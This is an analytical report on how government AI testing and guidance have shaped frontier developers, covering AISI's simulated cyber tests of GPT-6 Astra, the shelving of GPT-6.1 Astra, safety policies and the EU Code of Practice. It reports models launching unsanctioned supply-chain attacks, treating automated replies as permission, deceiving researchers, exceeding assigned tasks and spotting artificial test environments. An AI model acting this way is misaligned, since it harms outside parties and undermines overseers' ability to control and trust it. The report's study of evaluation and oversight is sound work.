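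Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic went further and temporarily stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them with new requirements for the organisations doing high-risk tests. These precautions were sensible, but for a time outsiders learned less about the models that most needed examining. An accident during a government test can therefore do indirect harm by interrupting other tests that might have found something important.

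### Testing GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

The incident also gave AISI evidence it would have struggled to get elsewhere. In its 2025 trends report, AISI had not yet found evidence that models spontaneously tried to copy themselves. Seven months later, it had watched an agent deceive real people without being told to, and it used that experience to design a safer test for OpenAI's next model.

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated cyber evaluations. Other AI models imitated the websites, software and people an agent would encounter, so nothing it did could affect anyone. The researchers generated 100 scenarios in which earlier attempts at a difficult task had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. They recorded how often each model attacked outsiders.

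GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of samples, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios. The cyber filters were again off, and would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

The test also produced advice that OpenAI and its customers could use immediately. In the ten scenarios most likely to cause trouble, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions against outside targets in 26 of 50 samples. When the researchers added one sentence forbidding anything not listed as permitted, it did so in 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, but treated a generic automated reply as consent in 44%. OpenAI could train the model to wait for a real answer, and customers could make sure a person is available to give one.

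The simulation protected bystanders but made the result easier to dispute. GPT-6 Astra sometimes detected that parts of its surroundings were artificial, and the researchers think this may explain some of its attacks. A company could argue that the model would have behaved better in a real setting. AISI can't easily disprove this without recreating the conditions that led to the July incident.

### Whether test results have held back releases

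AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to Souly and colleagues' *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The worrying result from this government tester did not stop OpenAI from launching the model in September, and AISI published its findings on the 28th. Launching it with the cyber filters on wasn't necessarily reckless. Souly and colleagues concluded that defences such as monitoring and sealed environments were becoming more important, and they didn't call for OpenAI to withhold the model. OpenAI may also have strengthened those defences because of what AISI found.

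On the day AISI published, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

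This resembles what AISI had found in the previous model, so AISI's results may have led OpenAI to look harder at its successor. But the published explanation rests on the company's own tests. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after those tests, although it had launched the previous model after a government test revealed unsanctioned attacks, which were a similar problem. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse. OpenAI may also be more willing to cancel a model because of its own tests, since it knows exactly what they measure and can run them throughout development.

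Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but objects to a private company making it. OpenAI loses customers when it delays a model, and less cautious competitors could use the delay to catch up. Investors had also been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so OpenAI may have had a financial reason to be careful that month, but that reason might not last.

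Anthropic had also decided on its own that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for public release. In that case the company influenced the government. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House began to reconsider its hands-off approach to AI after Anthropic's announcement, and that CAISI then gained new voluntary testing arrangements.

Government testing had more influence over a release when officials had already intervened. Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed off the market while CAISI checked its new filter, but only because an export control order had already removed the model. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, before CAISI's extra tests. In the cases without such an intervention, no government test is known to have delayed or restricted a launch, although this may have happened privately. A company that postponed a launch by a week to fix a flaw AISI had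 found would have little reason to announce it.

AISI's latest results came too late to influence a launch. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, which OpenAI was already offering to the public, had broken into AISI's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to break into it in every run. Unlike the network that Claude Mythos Preview had defeated in April, this one had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

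Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The model faced no security team, its cyber filters were off, and an error in the setup gave it a head start, so a real company might be much harder to attack. But the result makes the filters on the public version far more important, and OpenAI would now learn more from testing how long they withstand a determined attacker than from another demonstration of what the model can do without them.

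## What official guidance has changed at AI developers

The effects of official guidance are harder to trace than those of technical testing. When a government tester breaks a safeguard, the attack and the repair can both leave a record, but a company that adopts a recommended practice may have planned it already or copied it from a competitor. The safety policies that AI companies have published since 2023 are the best-documented case, because anyone can compare them with what officials had recommended.

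### From a British list to twelve company policies

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, five days before the first international AI Safety Summit. The paper describes nine processes that a developer could include in a safety policy, such as letting outsiders test its models and protecting the models from theft. The most demanding is "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it would need at each level of risk. The developer also prepares to pause development or release if a model reaches a threshold before those safeguards are ready. The paper recommends thresholds so specific that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one.

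The government encouraged leading companies to publish their own policies before the summit. But it called the paper a "potential menu" and wrote that developers were best placed to judge which processes applied to them.

In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such safety policies, and four more later did the same. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. So at least eight of the 20 companies had not published a policy that METR counted, although writing a document is one of the least demanding things a government can ask for.

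METR also counted how many policies contain each of several common elements. Most of these roughly match something in the British paper.

| Recommended in the 2023 paper | Policies with a similar element, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal accountability or outside checks | 12 |
| Protecting models from theft | 11 |
| Thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | 9 |
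| Evaluations at set stages | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

Promises to stop are less common than promises of safeguards and accountability, which demand less of developers. The counts also make some of the policies look stronger than they are. xAI describes thresholds that it "may utilize", which commits it to very little. Cohere's policy concentrates on problems such as insecure code and illegal discrimination, while the British paper was mainly about much more serious dangers.

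Several large companies also kept their thresholds vague. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, and careful observers could easily disagree about that. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the understanding of the risks is still developing. That argument is reasonable, but qualitative thresholds make it harder for outsiders to show that a company has broken its own policy. Magic and xAI rely more on numerical benchmarks, which is closer to what the British paper recommended.

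### Whether the guidance caused the policies

METR proposed this kind of policy in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September, a month before the British paper. The paper acknowledges that some developers were already using some of its processes, and six of its nine processes came from promises that many leading companies had made in July 2023. Much of the resemblance between the paper and the policies therefore comes from officials writing down what companies were already doing or had promised to do.

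The two processes that the government added to this list provide a better test. One was to monitor models for misuse and prevent it. Developers now do this widely, but they have their own reasons to, since misuse brings bad publicity and lawsuits. The other was to control and audit training data, partly to keep out material that could give a model dangerous skills. This recommendation had little visible effect on developers' policies. It isn't among the nine elements that METR found to be common, though individual developers may filter their data without making it part of a policy. In October 2026, AISI was still testing one form of data filtering. It found that filtering worked for openly released protein models, but that further training could sometimes undo the effect.

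The companies' vocabulary suggests that they learned at least as much from each other as from official guidance. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon sets "Critical Capability Thresholds". OpenAI and Microsoft both grade dangerous capabilities as "high" or "critical". The British paper used the term "risk thresholds".

There is better evidence that the Seoul commitments changed something. METR's first comparison of safety policies, in August 2024, covered three, and 16 months later there were 12. The later ones include some from companies such as Naver and G42, which had not led the early work on these policies. AISI followed up in September 2024 by announcing an invitation-only conference where companies and researchers would work on designing safety policies and putting them into practice.

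Comparing companies that signed the Seoul commitments with companies that didn't wouldn't show whether signing led them to publish a policy, because companies already willing to publish one were the most likely to sign. Binding rules were also coming, which may have prompted some companies to publish. The commitments most likely spread an existing practice to companies that would otherwise have adopted it later or not at all.

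Legislators then made parts of the practice compulsory. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk. A non-profit had proposed the idea about two years earlier, in 2023, and the British government had listed it as an option that same year. Voluntary guidance may have helped by giving legislators a practice that leading companies had already promised to follow and so could hardly call unworkable.

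### Anthropic's promise to pause

In December 2025, METR listed Anthropic's policy among those with conditions for halting both release and development. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics raised this in a November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

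Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, so it seemed more likely than most developers to keep this kind of promise under pressure. But all 12 policies METR studied allow for revision. Some revision is sensible, because a threshold written in 2023 may make no sense for a model built in 2026. Revision also lets a company withdraw a commitment before it becomes burdensome, without breaking its policy.

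Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause publicly, so the chance of discovery under the earlier decision rule was 100%. The loss on discovery was mostly criticism, and no government could fine Anthropic because the promise had been voluntary. A developer that paused could lose customers and staff, particularly if its competitors carried on.

Developers still sometimes choose to hold a model back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos and OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra. A written policy may have influenced these decisions by giving safety staff something to cite when arguing with colleagues. But outsiders can't rely on a company to make the same decision next time.

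A joint promise could reduce the disadvantage of pausing alone, because competitors would accept the same limits. In October 2026 the White House and some leading developers released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. The commitment is still voluntary, so a developer could leave when the terms became inconvenient.

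### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act, which sets out those duties in broad terms. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code in 2025 with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's announcement, reprinted in the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Developers don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

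By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed the Code. Meta had refused, and xAI had accepted only the safety and security chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter can't use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the duties that chapter covers.

Developers that sign the Code know better what officials will examine, because the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. The FDA's advice gives device makers similar assurance, though a developer that follows the Code doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. Signatories also have less paperwork and belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently.

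The Code is firmer than the British paper. Signatories "will" define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They also commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the Code defines as one that goes beyond best practice (METR, 2025). This definition discourages developers from agreeing on a comfortable minimum, but it makes it hard for a company to know when it has done enough.

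Advice was therefore still needed after the experts finished the Code. In October 2026, more than a year later, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret one of the Code's commitments. It explains that a developer must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the system works. The developer must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a healthy attitude to risk. The report adds a detailed checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

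The European stress test and Credit Suisse's failure suggest that this is a good subject for guidance, because criticism achieves little at a company with weak risk management. But such guidance is hard to enforce, because an official can easily check whether a developer has appointed a head of risk but needs far more access to find out whether that person can stop a launch.

### What the AI Office has asked for

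The AI Office's enforcement powers so far cover only models that came onto the market after the Act's duties began in August 2025. For older models, it has to wait until August 2027. Developers replace their models so quickly that this delay should matter little at the frontier.

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI had described how its safety, security and transparency work fitted the Code. The timing suggests that the approaching deadline influenced what OpenAI published, but a company can describe how its existing practices match a code without changing any of them.

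The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler infers from them that the Office expected companies to have written the necessary documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or met its three chapters another way. Makers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal problems that a developer leaves out of its answers.

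The EU AI Office then pursued the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An adviser without powers could only have accepted the documents or asked for more. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

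The duty to report incidents is also unclear. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but doesn't say precisely how serious an incident has to be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI filed no formal report about an incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Guidance could help with little effort, since a few worked examples would show developers where the threshold lies and leave them less excuse for not reporting.

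*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents. The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If published, the answers would be some of the best evidence available on what developers change and when. But they would not isolate the effect of the Code, because both companies had strong reasons of their own to improve security after such embarrassing failures.

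Uuk also describes an open letter in which three non-profit organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. The Italian banks' over-optimistic figures are a good reason to take this complaint seriously. The signatories also ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. By late November, no compulsory evaluation or fine had become public.

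The documented effects of the Code so far are mostly paperwork, with developers writing frameworks, comparing them with the Code and answering questions. METR's annotated framework from November 2025 separates the Code's requirements, SB 53's requirements and material that comes from neither. Researchers could use the same method on successive versions of a company's policy to see which changes followed which rule, but they would need access inside the company to learn whether engineers there had changed what they do.

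### A free advice service for small firms

The British, Seoul and EU documents all address companies as a group. A British pilot in 2024 and 2025 offered answers to individual companies' questions, and it is the clearest trial of advice on its own. The regulators for competition, data protection, communications and financial services ran it jointly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

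The AI and Digital Hub opened in April 2024 and ran for a year. It gave free, informal, non-binding advice to companies with an innovative product and a question that concerned at least two of the regulators. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports how it went.

| | AI and Digital Hub |
|---|---|
| Applications | 30 |
| Full responses | 9 |
| Partial responses | 11 |
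| Target time for a response | 8 weeks |
| Actual time for accepted applications | 93 to 169 days |
| Anonymised case studies published | 8 |
| Total cost, including set-up | £1,269,248 |

That comes to about £63,000 for each company that received an answer. The total includes set-up and marketing, so the average would fall if a permanent service answered more questions. Other companies could also learn from the case studies. But the service took between three and almost six months to answer a question, against a target of two, because staff had to help applicants refine their questions, some of the regulators' policies were still changing, and every regulator involved had to approve each answer.

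An independent evaluation found that users understood the rules better, felt more confident and saved time and money. One applicant told the DRCF that without the advice it would have launched in the UK without knowing which requirements existed. Another company made the UK a priority market after receiving guidance. The evidence for these benefits comes from interviews and feedback, with no comparison with similar companies that received no help. The evaluation measured clarity and commercial confidence, so it provides almost no evidence on whether the advice made any product safer.

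### Whether a frontier developer would use such a service

Most of the Hub's applicants were small or micro businesses, and some didn't know the rules well enough to ask a useful question. The regulators could help because they knew far more about the law than the applicants did. Frontier developers, by contrast, employ their own lawyers and know more about their models than any official. If one of them asked whether its system for monitoring AI agents was good enough, an official who had never attacked such a system would have little to tell it.

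Officials could still answer some questions better than the developer's own staff. They know how they intend to interpret a vague rule, such as the EU's threshold for reporting incidents. They may also have secret information about attackers or have seen which defences failed at other companies. A useful advice service for frontier developers would have to focus on these questions, and officials would learn much of what they need from testing.

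AI developers would need answers faster than the Hub's users did. OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of launching GPT-6 Astra, so even the Hub's fastest response would have arrived after a newer model was available. A single institute could avoid the delays caused by having several regulators approve each answer. It could also answer questions about methods that a developer reuses across models.

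Confidentiality would be harder to protect than it was for the Hub, which could publish anonymised case studies because its users came from a large population of small companies. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one had asked for advice. The adviser could combine lessons from several companies before publishing them, but this would delay publication and remove some of the detail that makes the lessons useful.

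The regulators learned from the pilot too, about new technology and about working with each other. For frontier AI, this may be the larger benefit. But a developer will willingly spend its engineers' time explaining its systems to officials only if it gets something useful in return or expects the same officials to make decisions about its products.

### AISI's paper on technical practice

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is better placed than the Hub to give developers useful advice, because it can draw on what happened when its staff attacked several companies' systems. On 12 October 2026, AISI published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, based on three years of testing and research. The paper followed a speech in which the Prime Minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely.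 AISI argues that recent progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage AI's risks.

AISI says it does not want to mandate requirements. It wants to develop best practice with companies, and hopes this could later inform formal technical standards. The paper resembles the government's 2023 menu in this respect, but it draws on different evidence. In 2023 officials collected ideas from companies, academics and civil society, and accepted that some might prove unworkable. By 2026 AISI could rely on failures its own staff had seen, including the incident in its cyber tests.

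AISI had already turned testing experience into guidance on a smaller scale. In February 2025 it published its principles for evaluating safeguards with a template that developers could fill in. It also shares measures against particular risks directly with developers. Developers could find this advice more useful than a list of general processes because they can compare it with the attack that prompted it.

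It is too early to know whether the October paper has changed anything. Developers that already work closely with AISI are the most likely to adopt the paper's recommendations, but they may have been making similar changes anyway. California and the EU could also turn the recommendations into legal requirements, as they did with safety policies, which would make it harder to separate the effect of the advice from that of the law.

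AISI could make its influence easier to measure by recording which developers already use each practice and checking again after a year. Its testers could then attack the systems of developers that had adopted a practice and those that hadn't, and compare the results. The comparison would be rough with so few companies, but it would measure whether the advice had made a system harder to break. The Hub's interviews and METR's counts of written policies can't measure that.
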